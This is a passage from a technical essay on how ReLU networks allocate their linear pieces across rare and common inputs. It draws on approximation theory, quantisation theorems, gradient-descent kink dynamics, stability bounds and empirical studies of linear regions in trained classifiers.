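With d inputs the pieces are cells in a d-dimensional space. If a cell has sides of length h, its volume is h^d, and there are n = h^(−d) cells per unit volume. Let K stand for the curvature of the target, which plays the part of |f''|. The squared error at a typical point is still proportional to K²h⁴, so each cell contributes about pK²h^(d+4) to the average. Adding up the cells gives a total proportional to

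∫ p K² · n^(−4/d) dx.

Making an extra cell equally valuable everywhere leads to

n ∝ (p K²)^(d/(d+4)).

The RMS error, which is proportional to Kh², then becomes

RMS error ∝ K^(d/(d+4)) · p^(−2/(d+4)).

When d = 1, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The next table compares two regions of equal volume and curvature as d grows, where one region has 10,000 times the density of the other.

| Input dimensions | Cells in the common region for each cell in the rare one | RMS error in the rare region, relative to the common one |
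| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 720 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 7,000 | 1.2 |
| 784 | 9,500 | 1.02 |

As the number of dimensions rises, the distribution of cells matches the distribution of the data more closely. The errors in different regions still become more alike, because the error depends on the length of a cell's sides, and in higher dimensions that length changes less with the number of cells. If one region has 7,000 times fewer cells than another of the same size, its cells are 7,000 times as long in one dimension, but their sides are only 9% longer in 100 dimensions.

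For the same reason, extra cells reduce the error very little in high dimensions. Doubling the number of cells cuts the error by 75% in one dimension, but by only 1.4% in 100 dimensions. Common inputs get nearly all the cells, yet their errors are similar to those of rare inputs because extra cells barely improve the fit anywhere.

This weakens the fourth premise, that a network behaves crudely where it allocates little capacity. The approximation could be nearly as accurate in a rare region with a tiny share of the cells as in a common one.

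The bottom rows of the table aren't reliable predictions for real networks, because the derivation requires cells that are small compared with the target's bends. In 100 dimensions, just halving each side of a cube produces about 10³⁰ cells, far more than a network could adjust separately. The derivation also allows cells to be placed anywhere, whereas the kink of a first-layer unit crosses the whole input space.

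Real data may also vary in fewer dimensions than it has inputs. Photographs of one object from different angles, for example, vary in only a few ways even if each has thousands of pixels. *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution* (Liu, Cheng and Liao, 2025) considers data spread evenly over a smooth surface inside a larger space. How quickly an adaptive approximation improves with more cells then depends on the dimension of the surface, not that of the surrounding space. If the data varied in ten ways, the row for ten dimensions would apply, with an error ratio of about four.

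### When the density drops out

The exponent 2/5 comes from squared error. If the aim is to minimise the largest error anywhere, the best placement makes |f''|h²/8 the same for every piece, and so

n ∝ √|f''|.

This is de Boor's rule for straight pieces. It doesn't include p, so every input that can occur counts equally, however rare it is. In the two-stretch example, the halves get 36 and 37 pieces, and the largest error is about 0.0002. The split that minimises the average allows errors of up to 0.0025 in the rare half.

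Other losses fall between these two or lie beyond squared error. If the loss is the error raised to the power q, the same derivation gives

n ∝ (p |f''|^q)^(1/(2q+1)).

Input frequency affects the error less when the loss penalizes large errors more heavily. With absolute error (q = 1), the RMS error in the rare half is about 460 times that in the common half. The ratio is 40 with squared error and 7.7 with the fourth power.

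Classifiers and language models usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. When errors are small, this divergence behaves like a squared error whose weight varies across inputs. The exponents for squared error are therefore a reasonable guide when the fit is already good, with the density multiplied by this weight.

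#### Rounding numbers to a fixed list

Engineers faced a simpler version of the problem when they began to store sound and other signals as digits. A quantiser replaces each incoming number with the nearest entry on a finite list of levels. Gray and Neuhoff (1998) trace the theory of quantisers with many levels to a 1948 paper by Bennett in *Quantization*. Gallager (2006) writes in *Principles of Digital Communications I* that "it is desirable to treat very rare inputs differently from very common inputs".

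Panter and Dite gave the classical answer for squared error in 1951. Where inputs have density p, a rounding cell of length h contributes ph³/12 to the average squared error, so the best density of levels is proportional to the cube root of p. With 73 levels, the two-stretch example would have about 70 in the common half and 3 in the rare half, and the typical rounding error would be about 22 times as large in the rare half.

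Zador's theorem covers any number of dimensions. Quattrocchi (2024), in *Asymptotics for optimal empirical quantization of measures*, gives a short informal derivation, in which the best density of points is proportional to

p^(d/(d+r))

when the aim is to minimise the average of the distance raised to the power r. The formula for straight pieces has the same form, with r = 4 and pK² in place of p. The exponent is 4 because the error of a straight piece grows with the square of its length, and the loss squares it again.

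Quattrocchi mentions choosing sites for schools as an application. Suppose a planner wants to minimise the average squared distance to the nearest school, so that d and r are both 2 and the exponent is ½. If an urban district has 100 times the population density of a rural one, it should have ten times as many schools per square kilometre, and rural pupils will travel about three times as far. If every school must instead have the same number of pupils, the density of schools is proportional to population density, and the urban district gets 100 times as many schools per square kilometre.

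According to Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, Zador's thesis in the 1960s dealt mainly with evenly spread data, a later extension had a gap, and Graf and Luschgy published the first complete proof of the theorem in 2000. Boutoille and Pagès extend the theorem to a family of error measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The exponent stays the same, but the density is multiplied by a factor that depends on how sharply the error measure curves at each point.

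#### Codes of variable length

The best spacing of a quantiser's levels may not depend on the input density, even when the aim is still to minimise average squared error. When the number of levels is fixed, a rarely used level counts as much towards the limit as a common one. The limit can instead be on the average number of bits sent, with short codes for common levels and long codes for rare ones. Gish and Pierce showed in 1968 that an evenly spaced grid is then best when the cells are small.

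This is because the effects of frequency cancel out. Halving the cells in one stretch adds one bit to the code of every number that falls there, so the average number of bits rises in proportion to how often numbers fall there. The average error falls in proportion to the same frequency. Refining a rare stretch therefore adds few bits on average, but reduces the average error by correspondingly little. In the two-stretch example, all cells would have the same length, and codes for the rare half would be about 13 bits longer.

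An ordinary network is more like the fixed list. Its parameters exist whether or not the current input uses them, so a piece that serves one input in 10,000 takes as many parameters as a piece that serves nearly all of them. The second premise depends on this fact as well as on the average loss.

Some formats allow no choice of spacing, and then rare values can make common ones less accurate. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) reviews ways to store a language model's numbers in only four bits. The fast hardware routines use one scale for a whole group of numbers, and the largest number in the group sets that scale. If the largest is 70 and there are seven evenly spaced levels above zero, the levels are 10 apart and every positive number below 5 rounds to zero. Many of the reviewed methods therefore spread such outliers across the group before rounding.

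### Theorems that allow a rough fit

Modern theorems about deep networks often measure error as training does, by averaging over the data. They can then guarantee high accuracy with a smaller network, because the network doesn't need to be as accurate where data are scarce.

Liu and colleagues build on a method that repeatedly divides the input space into smaller cubes. They fit a polynomial on each cube and measure how much the fit changes when smaller cubes replace that cube. They keep the cubes where this change exceeds a threshold, along with the larger cubes that contain them. The resulting mesh is fine in some places and coarse in others.

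The change in the fit is averaged over the data, so it counts for less where inputs are rare. If two cubes differ in frequency by a factor of 10,000, the fit has to change 100 times as much in the rarer cube to pass the same threshold. Where there are no data, irregularity in the target doesn't affect the result. Liu and colleagues prove that a deep ReLU network can match the accuracy of such a mesh, using a number of parameters that depends on how quickly the mesh grows as the threshold falls.

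Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, set aside a low-density region altogether. They choose a set that contains all but a small share of the data and count the small cubes needed to cover it. The effective Minkowski dimension describes how quickly this count grows as the cubes shrink. It can be much lower than the number of input variables, because the few data points outside the set don't have to be covered.

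Their theorem says that a network whose size depends mainly on this effective dimension can achieve an average squared error of at most

ε² + 4τ.

The first term is the error on S, which a larger network can reduce. The second covers the error outside S. The target and the network's output both stay between −1 and 1, so their difference is at most 2 and its square at most 4. The proof uses no other information about the fit outside S, and the network could be as wrong there as those limits allow.

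Both theorems show that there are weights whose average error is below some bound. They also show that good average accuracy is compatible with a very poor fit at low density, but not that such a fit is inevitable, since those weights might also fit rare inputs well.

Neglecting the rare region adds relatively little to the total error only while the error on the common inputs is large by comparison. In the two-stretch example with nine pieces, the best split puts eight on the common half and one on the rare half. The rare half gets a second piece once the total reaches ten.

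## How training moves the kinks

Gradient descent adjusts the weights and biases in small steps, and the kinks move as a result. It does not compare how much one more piece would reduce the average loss in each part of the input space, although the best placement of the kinks depends on that comparison. The third premise is that training finds the allocation that gives the lowest average loss. Whether it does depends on the combined effect of these steps.

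### What moves one kink

Take a single unit in a network with one input and one hidden layer. If its incoming weight is w, its bias b and its outgoing weight v, its kink lies at β = −b/w and the size of the slope change there is |w·v|. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, work out how fast the kink moves when gradient descent takes very small steps:

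speed of the kink = (v/w) · (E₀ + β · E₁)

E₀ is the sum of the errors (output minus target) on the examples for which the unit is on. E₁ is the sum of the same errors, each multiplied by its input. If the loss is an average, both sums are divided by the total number of examples. Examples for which the unit is off have no effect.

In the two-stretch example, suppose a unit has its kink at 1.2, in the rare half. If the unit is on to the right of the kink, only 0.008% of inputs affect it, so the kink hardly moves unless the errors there are enormous. If the unit is on to the left, 99.992% of inputs affect it, nearly all of them in the common half, where the unit contributes only a straight line. Training adjusts that line, and the kink moves as a side effect, whether or not the move improves the fit in the rare half.

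### Kinks that stay and kinks that gather

Two networks that start out as the same function can train very differently because the speed of a kink depends on the factor v/w. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes v/w 100 times smaller. At first, the kink therefore moves 100 times more slowly, while the slope change at the kink adjusts about 100 times faster.

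*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that v² − w² − b² stays constant for each unit when the training steps are very small. If this quantity is strongly negative, the kinks barely move and training mostly changes how sharp they are. This is called the kernel regime. If it is strongly positive, the kinks move freely, which is called the adaptive regime.

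A network in the kernel regime amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of bends. Williams and colleagues prove what it learns when it has a very large number of units and the outgoing weights start near zero. Among all curves that pass through every training example, it approaches the one with the smallest value of

∫ f''(x)² / ν(x) dx,

where ν(x) measures how densely the kinks lay near x at the start. A bend costs three times as much where ν is a third as large. If the kinks start out evenly spread, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The input density p(x) does not appear in the formula. A rare stretch simply keeps the kinks it started with, which may be too few or more than its share.

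Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, bound how far any kink moves in this regime. They train only the positions of the kinks, which start at random points between −1 and 1. The bound shrinks as the network gets wider, and is three to five times smaller for a network 100 times as wide. They conclude that this kind of analysis can't guarantee results as good as those of freely placed knots, because the kinks stay too close to their starting positions to adapt to the target.

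In the adaptive regime, the kinks gather at training examples, and the function approaches a chain of straight lines joined at those examples. According to Williams and colleagues, kinks collect at an example whose error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of its neighbours' errors. For instance, if the output is too low at one example and too high at the examples on either side, a kink at the middle one would reduce all three errors. A single rare example can therefore attract kinks if its error stands out from those around it, and so can an example that was recorded wrongly.

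The kernel regime is easier to analyse, but Williams and colleagues note that large networks in practice don't stay in it, since their early weights move far from their initial values.

### Data points that attract and repel

Sahs and colleagues explain why the examples themselves have such an effect. Suppose everything in the network stays fixed except the position of one kink. The loss, plotted against that position, is a chain of parabolas joined at the training examples, because the unit switches on or off for an example when its kink moves past it. What happens at an example depends on the two parabolas that meet there. For an example at 0.5, there are three possibilities:

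- Both parabolas have their lowest points on the same side, say at 0.6 and 0.7. A kink coming from the left passes the example and carries on.
- The left parabola is lowest at 0.4 and the right one at 0.6. A kink on either side moves away, so the example repels kinks.
- The left parabola is lowest at 0.6 and the right one at 0.4. A kink coming from the left heads for 0.6, but as soon as it crosses 0.5 the other parabola sends it back. The example attracts kinks, and they settle there.

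An example can change type during training, because the parabolas shift as the other units change. If an attracting example starts to repel, the cluster of kinks there splits and the two halves move apart. If it becomes an example that kinks can pass, the cluster moves off intact. A cluster can stay in place for some time before either change happens.

Sahs and colleagues also trained networks on random data with different starting weights. They multiplied the incoming weights by a factor α and divided the outgoing ones by it, as in the tenfold example above. With evenly spread kinks and α = 3, the trained function differed from straight lines between the examples by only 0.03 on average. With α = 100, it differed from a cubic spline by 0.03. When α was very small, the kinks formed tight clusters at only some of the examples, and the function fitted the data less closely. With a standard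 random start, which places most kinks near zero, the straight-line behaviour disappeared, and the average difference from straight lines was never below 0.115.

Starting positions also mattered when Sahs and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave that extended well away from zero. They found that kinks could not move very far, even when the network had plenty of them. Spreading the kinks evenly over the data at the start reduced the average test loss from 4.1 to 2.3, although results with the standard start varied widely between runs. The even spread made little difference for a quadratic curve. So a rare stretch of inputs that starts with few kinks may still have few after training, however many the network has elsewhere.

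### Ordinary training against the best placement

Appella and colleagues compared ordinary training directly with the best placement. One of their targets was

tanh(100(x − 0.25)), for x between 0 and 1.

This function is almost flat at −1, climbs to almost 1 within a few hundredths of x = 0.25, and is almost flat again after that. The best placement puts most of the kinks around the climb.

For ordinary training, they minimised the squared error with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Their two-stage alternative first moved the kinks until the estimated error was about the same for every piece (the equidistribution rule), then fitted the slopes. The error after ordinary training was many orders of magnitude larger than with the two-stage method, which reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 kinks. Even a network of 64 smooth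 tanh units, a type that had trained better than ReLUs on gentler targets, only reached 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ on this one.

Part of the problem was where the kinks ended up. In networks of 16 ReLU units, Appella and colleagues saw kinks cross, merge and leave the interval over 50,000 training steps. On a single arch of a sine wave, the squared error was 0.0039 when the kinks started at random positions and about 800 times smaller when they all started inside the interval. On a short burst of rapid oscillation, starting them all inside the interval made almost no difference, and the kinks showed no sign of gathering where the target bent most.

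#### Why good positions are not enough

Appella and colleagues also fixed the kinks in nearly the best positions and trained only the slopes, but progress was still very slow. They attribute this to a large condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's curvature in its most curved direction to that in its flattest. A step small enough for the most curved direction makes hardly any progress along the flattest one.

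For the tanh target with 64 kinks, the condition number κ was 63 million when the function was described by the outputs of ReLUs, but only 3.7 when it was described by its height at each kink. The paper quotes a formula for classical optimisers in which the speed depends on (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). If each step multiplies the error by this amount, one step removes about two thirds of the error when κ is 3.7, but halving the error takes about 2,750 steps when κ is 63 million. With the ReLU description, κ grows with the fourth power of the number of kinks, so doubling the kinks makes it 16 times as large.

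This happens because changing a ReLU unit's slope alters the output from its kink, past any other kinks, to the end of the interval. Units with neighbouring kinks produce almost the same output, so a small local correction takes several large changes that nearly cancel. In the two-stretch example, if a unit has its kink in the common half and is active to the right of it, changing its slope also tilts the function across the whole rare half, where there are few examples to correct the tilt.

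Preconditioning, which here means rewriting the slopes as heights, training those and converting back, fixes this problem. With well-placed kinks and preconditioning, the ReLU network became as accurate as the best free-knot approximation. But the method requires the target's second derivative, which people training on ordinary data rarely know.

These experiments used evenly spread inputs, so they tested whether kinks respond to how much the target bends, but not whether kinks respond to how often inputs occur. The best placement depends on both. Networks that fail to put their kinks where the target bends can't reach that placement, so the strict form of the third premise fails for these networks.

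### Rare stretches take longer to learn

Frequency has a clearer effect on how long training takes. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, study very wide networks in the kernel regime. Any target can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, where low frequencies give its broad shape and high frequencies its fine detail. They find that learning a wave of frequency k near an input x takes a time of order

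k^d / p(x).

The inputs here lie on the surface of a sphere in d-dimensional space, so d is 2 for a circle. Learning takes four times as long on a circle when the frequency doubles, and twice as long when the input density halves.

Density matters because each example adds a push to the gradient, so a region with four times as many examples gets four times the push. Frequency also matters, since the peaks and troughs of a fine wave lie close together and their pushes largely cancel.

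Basri and colleagues prove a version of this rule for a circle divided into regions of constant density, where the least dense region determines the total learning time. In an experiment with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. For higher dimensions, the rule is a conjecture based on simulations. On an ordinary sphere, the network learned a region with four times the density only about three times as fast. Basri and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive those experiments are to sampling.

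Suppose one region of the circle has 10,000 times the density of another, and a wave of frequency 1 takes 100 steps to learn in the common region. The rule then gives these times.

| Frequency of the wave | Steps in the common region | Steps in the rare region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |

After a million steps, the network has learned waves up to frequency 100 in the common region but only up to frequency 1 in the rare one. This 100-fold difference in detail is much larger than in the best placement for the two-stretch example, where the common half got 6.3 times as many pieces. If training stops then, the function is far too smooth in the rare region, even if the network has ample capacity to fit it. With enough more training, the difference would disappear.

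In higher dimensions, the same wave still takes 10,000 times as long to learn in the rare region, but the difference in detail is smaller. With d = 10, the common region would have learned frequencies only 2.5 times as high as the rare region, because fine detail is slow to learn everywhere. A wave of frequency 2 takes about 1,000 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1.

When examples are noisy, people often stop training early, before the network starts to fit the noise. In an example from Basri and colleagues with one dense and one sparse region, the network needed 40 passes through the data to learn the broad shape in the sparse region. By then it had also fitted most of the high-frequency component in the dense region. If that component were noise, no single stopping time would suit both regions.

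### Solutions where gradient descent can stay

So far, rare stretches have come out too smooth, but the size of the training steps can also make them too irregular.

Suppose that near a minimum the loss is ½λθ², where θ is a single parameter and λ measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient descent step of size η replaces θ with (1 − ηλ)θ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ overshoots zero but gets closer to it. If λ is 21, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, and θ moves further away. Gradient descent can stay near the minimum only if λ is at most 2/η, which is 20 here. With many parameters, this limit applies to the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, and a minimum within the limit is called stable. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite extensive evidence that the sharpest curvature tends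 to rise during training until it hovers around 2/η.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, turn this limit into a bound on the kinks. For any stable minimum of a network with one hidden layer,

Σ |vₖ| · ‖wₖ‖ · g(k) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1) · √(2L).

The sum runs over the units. |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖ is the size of the slope change at unit k's kink, R is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs, and L is the training loss. The weight g(k) determines how much each slope change counts towards the limit. To find it, calculate

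P² · D · √(1 + M²)

for each side of the kink and take the smaller result. P is the share of the training examples on that side, D is their average distance from the kink, and M is the distance from the origin to their average position.

A kink with few examples on one side has a small g, so its slope change can be large. The curvature of the loss with respect to a unit's own weights is an average over all examples, and examples where the unit is off contribute zero, so a unit that is on for few examples can have large weights without making the loss too sharp. The same is true of a unit that is on for nearly all examples, since it equals a straight line plus a unit that is on only for the remaining few.

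A unit that is on for 1% of the examples has a P² of 0.0001, while one that is on for 50% has a P² of 0.25. This factor alone allows the first unit a slope change 2,500 times as large. The distance D usually widens the difference. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, these units could have their kinks at 0.98 and 0. The average distance beyond the kink is then 0.01 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second, and g differs by a factor of about 100,000.

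The effect is stronger in higher dimensions. For inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, Liang and colleagues show that g shrinks in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2) as the kink's distance t from the centre approaches 1. In ten dimensions, this formula gives a g about 240 million times smaller at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. The share of inputs within 0.1 of the edge also grows, from 10% in one dimension to 65% in ten.

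### Neural shattering

Liang and colleagues tested whether training produces such rarely active units. They drew 512 inputs uniformly from a ten-dimensional ball. The target function was linear, so fitting it required no kinks, and they added noise with a variance of 1 to its values. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units in two ways.

One network was trained with a large step size of 0.9, and the sharpest curvature of its loss hovered around 2 divided by the step size, or about 2.2. Each of its units ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples, but many weights stayed large. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the kinks cut the data into many small pieces. The other network was trained with a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. All its units remained active and its weights stayed small. The mean squared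 error was 1.105 for the shattered network and 0.055 for the one with weight decay.

These two numbers most likely measure distance from the noise-free target, although the paper calls them training errors, which suggests a comparison with the noisy values the networks trained on. If they were measured against the noisy values, the network with weight decay would have fitted the noise almost perfectly, yet the paper concludes that it avoided overfitting. One of the paper's theorems also measures error against the noise-free target at the training inputs, and a figure caption lists "training loss" and "training MSE" as separate quantities, one falling as the other rises. A network that reproduced every noisy value would have an error of about 1 against the noise-free target, so 1.105 means that the shattered network's error was roughly as large as the noise.

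The score of 0.055 is less impressive than it looks, because the target varies so little over the ball that a network that always outputs zero would score about 0.083. The two networks differed in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But weight decay does act on the units that the stability limit misses, because it penalizes a large weight equally however rarely the unit is on.

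In one dimension, by contrast, Qiao and colleagues prove that with evenly spaced inputs and enough noisy examples, no stable minimum fits every example exactly unless the step size is tiny. They also prove that in the interior of the data, stable minima with low enough training error estimate the target at nearly the best possible rate. When inputs are evenly spread, that interior can be the middle two thirds of the interval. Their guarantees don't cover the ends, where g is too small to restrict the function.

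### A thin edge and a gap

The value of g depends on how much data lies beyond a kink, so the density around the kink doesn't determine g. Two rare stretches with the same density can have very different limits.

In the two-stretch example, the rare half is at the edge of the data. A kink at 1.5 has only 0.005% of the inputs beyond it. Its g is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 50 million times smaller than the g of a kink at 0.5, in the middle of the common half.

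Now suppose half of the common inputs lie between 2 and 3 instead. Inputs between 1 and 2 are as rare as before, but they now fall in a gap between two clusters. A kink at 1.5 has half of all the inputs on each side, at an average distance of 1. Its g is about 0.28, which is 17 times as large as for a kink in the middle of the left-hand cluster.

With a step size of 0.1 and a training loss of zero, the right-hand side of the bound is 9.5. Slope changes near 1.5 could then add up to at most 34 if the rare stretch is a gap, but to more than seven billion if it is an edge. Stability therefore keeps the function fairly smooth across the gap but barely restricts it at the edge. The bound is only an upper limit, so the slope changes in a trained network may add up to much less.

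Suppose a hospital treats many infants and many elderly people but hardly anyone in between, and a model predicts something from age alone. The model's output can't bend very sharply around age 40, in the gap between the two groups, but a few unusual records could bend it a great deal around age 105, at the edge of the data.

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) extends this distinction to more dimensions with a measure called half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that can lie on one side of a flat boundary through it. In the examples above, the point 1.5 has a depth of one half when it lies in the gap and 0.00005 when it lies at the edge. Any kink that passes through a deep point has plenty of data on both sides, so the stability limit restricts it. For shallow regions, the proof does not control the function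 and uses only the share of the data that lies there.

The shape of the dataset therefore matters. If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, every point is shallow, and the paper constructs stable networks that fit every example exactly, including the noise. If the inputs lie in a few low-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the guarantees depend on the dimension of those balls and are much stronger. Real data such as photographs may be closer to this second case.

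### Too smooth or too irregular

Where data is thin, the learned function can therefore be too smooth or too irregular. It may be too smooth because training stopped before the network learned the detail there, or because the inputs lie in a gap in the data, where stability makes sharp bends less likely. It may be too irregular because the inputs lie at an edge of the data, where a few noisy examples can produce steep slopes. The starting weights can also leave irregularities. Sahs and colleagues compared networks with a smooth and a spiky starting function. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the spiky start led to much larger errors on new inputs because gradient descent had preserved much of the initial shape. In stretches without data, the trained function was rougher when the starting weights varied more and smoother when the network was wider.

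This complicates the fourth premise, which links crude behaviour to having too few pieces. Near an edge, errors can come from kinks that are too sharp, and adding units would not necessarily help. In the shattering experiment, the network had four times as many units as examples.

These results come from simple settings. The stability bounds cover networks with one hidden layer, and the clearest formulas assume inputs spread evenly through a ball. For other data, g depends on the full shape of the distribution and is harder to interpret. The rule for learning times assumes that the kinks barely move, and the work on attracting and repelling examples deals with a single input.

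Depth could reduce the difference between edges and gaps. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it can be rarely active only if that boundary lies near the edge of the data. A unit in a later layer can be active on just a small patch in the middle, like the one that produces a pyramid over a diamond-shaped base. If such units can also have large weights without making the loss too sharp, a deep network could be irregular in a gap as well as at an edge.

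## Where trained networks have been found to bend

For deep networks, researchers have mostly measured where the kinks end up rather than how they move. If the third premise holds, both input frequency and the target's curvature should affect where a trained network bends. In classification, the target bends at the decision boundary, where the correct class changes, and this boundary may be far from the common inputs.

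### Fewer kinks near the training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of image classifiers and measured their sensitivity in two ways. They calculated how much the predicted probabilities change when an image changes slightly. They also counted how often units switch on or off as the image moves along a path, which in a ReLU network is the number of kinks along that path.

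One study measured sensitivity in two ways along three kinds of closed path through the input space of a network that classified every MNIST training image correctly. The first was a random ellipse that passed nowhere near a real image. The second was an ellipse through three images of different digits, with blends of those digits in between. The third passed through three images of the same digit, whose blends still look roughly like that digit. By both measures, the network was less sensitive near the training images than away from them. A map of the kinks in the last hidden layer also showed that, after training, there were few of them around the training images.

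The probabilities have low sensitivity partly because the network is confident. With two classes, the slope of the predicted probability P is proportional to P(1 − P), so a small change in the network's internal scores moves the probability 250 times less at P = 0.999 than at P = 0.5. The count of switching units isn't affected in this way. Novak and colleagues studied only image classification, and they warn against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be less reason to favour insensitive functions.

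### A fall, a rise and a second fall

Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity around individual inputs throughout very long training runs. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They also trained a small transformer on modular addition and a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare.

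Local complexity around the data typically went through three phases:

1. It fell at the start of training. This phase depends on the starting weights and was missing when they were unusually large.
2. It rose, generally until the network fitted the training data.
3. It fell again, often long after the network had fitted the data.

Hanin and Rolnick had similarly seen the number of regions along lines through MNIST images dip early and then recover, but they trained for only 20 passes through the data. In one MNIST run by Humayun and colleagues, with 1,000 training images and 100,000 steps, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. Around the same time, the network became more resistant to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

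In the MNIST network, local complexity also fell at random points during the last phase, so the kinks weren't simply moving from the data into empty space. Humayun and colleagues computed every linear region in flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space and found that the kinks had gathered along the decision boundary. In one network, two patches near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, about three times as many as the 33,273 and 32,018 in two patches of the same size away from it.

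The Shakespeare model showed a similar pattern. Late in training, local complexity was lower near three training points than elsewhere in the plane through them, especially in the deeper layers. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since the model was small and most points in such a plane don't correspond to any text.

In the middle phase, local complexity rose sharply around training images but not around test images in the fully connected MNIST networks, while in the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks it rose almost equally around both. Humayun and colleagues did not compare rare images with common ones, but if rare inputs behave the same way, a fully connected network could have many kinks around a rare training example and few around a new input of the same kind.

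### When the kinks stay near the data

The clearest exception involves batch normalisation, a common step in image networks. It shifts and scales each unit's input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch of examples, then applies a second, learned scale and shift. Humayun and colleagues cite a proof that the first shift minimises the average squared distance between each unit's kink and the data. Common inputs have more weight in that average, so the first shift ties kinks directly to input density.

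The effect is strong in the two-stretch example. Until the learned shift moves away from zero, every first-layer kink lies at the average input, 0.5001. To put a kink at 1.5, in the middle of the rare half, the learned shift would have to be about 3.5 times as large as the learned scale.

In a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, local complexity around the data was higher than without it, did not fall early in training and fell less later. The network also did not become more resistant to adversarial examples late in training. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet photo dataset, local complexity around test images kept rising throughout training.

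The kinks moved to the boundary sooner in wider and deeper networks, and in networks trained on a larger number of correctly labelled images. Random labels delayed the move, with a longer delay when there were more of them. Weight decay could speed up or slow down the move, and strong weight decay could prevent the final fall.

Memorising more doesn't always produce more regions. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) describes a network with three layers of 32 units trained on random data. The number of regions grew with the number of examples at first, but at 2,000 examples both the accuracy and the number of regions dropped, and at 10,000 the number of regions was close to its lowest. An overloaded network may therefore form fewer regions in total instead of spreading the same number more thinly. This differs from the failure in the first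 premise, which assumes that the network uses all its pieces.

### Why a classifier can be flat where inputs are common

In a classifier, a low density of kinks around common inputs usually doesn't mean the network fits them poorly. If every image in some part of the input space shows a seven, the correct output is the same throughout that part, and a flat function fits it perfectly without any kinks. The function only has to change at the boundaries between classes.

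The formula for the best placement with one input gives the same result, since it puts no kinks where the target is straight, however common the inputs are. It also shows that rare inputs can have more kinks around them than common ones and still get a worse fit. Suppose inputs near a boundary are 10,000 times rarer than inputs in the middle of a class, but the target bends 1,000 times as sharply there. The boundary should then have about 2.5 times as many pieces per unit length, but the typical error there would still be about 160 times as large, because the extra pieces are too few to offset the sharper bends.

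The final position of the kinks in Humayun and colleagues' classifiers therefore broadly agrees with approximation theory, as the researchers point out. They can't explain why the kinks move there so late, and they didn't test whether the number of kinks at the boundary is right for the average loss, as the third premise requires.

Flatness is harmful when the correct answer changes within an area the network treats as uniform. The patient with giant cell myocarditis is an example, because the condition can look much like an ordinary heart attack, and a model that is flat across both kinds of patient would give them the same answer. To separate them, the model needs a boundary around a small group of rare cases among many common ones.

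### Regression has to follow the curve

In regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as a price or a temperature, the target function may bend anywhere, including where inputs are common, so a network can't fit it well by being flat around its data. Humayun and colleagues trained a small network on a function that equals sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) where x₁ is negative and equals zero everywhere else. The network's linear regions were much denser in the half where the function curves.

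Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, exactly mapped every linear region in small regression networks with two inputs. They trained the networks on an evenly spaced grid, so input density could not explain any pattern in the regions. One target was a set of circular ripples, sin(r)/r, where r is the distance from the centre. The regions of a network with five layers of five units followed the ripples, and those of a two-layer network followed them in less detail. On another target, the deeper network reproduced nine similar patterns with only five units per layer, which Joyce and Verschelde connect with the folding construction.

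This seems to conflict with Appella and colleagues' experiments, in which the kinks of small one-layer networks showed no sign of gathering where a rapidly oscillating target bent most. Depth is one possible explanation, since Joyce and Verschelde's deeper networks followed their targets more closely. Joyce and Verschelde also judged the patterns by eye, whereas Appella and colleagues compared the error with that of a nearly optimal placement. A network can put its kinks in roughly the right areas and still be far from the best fit.

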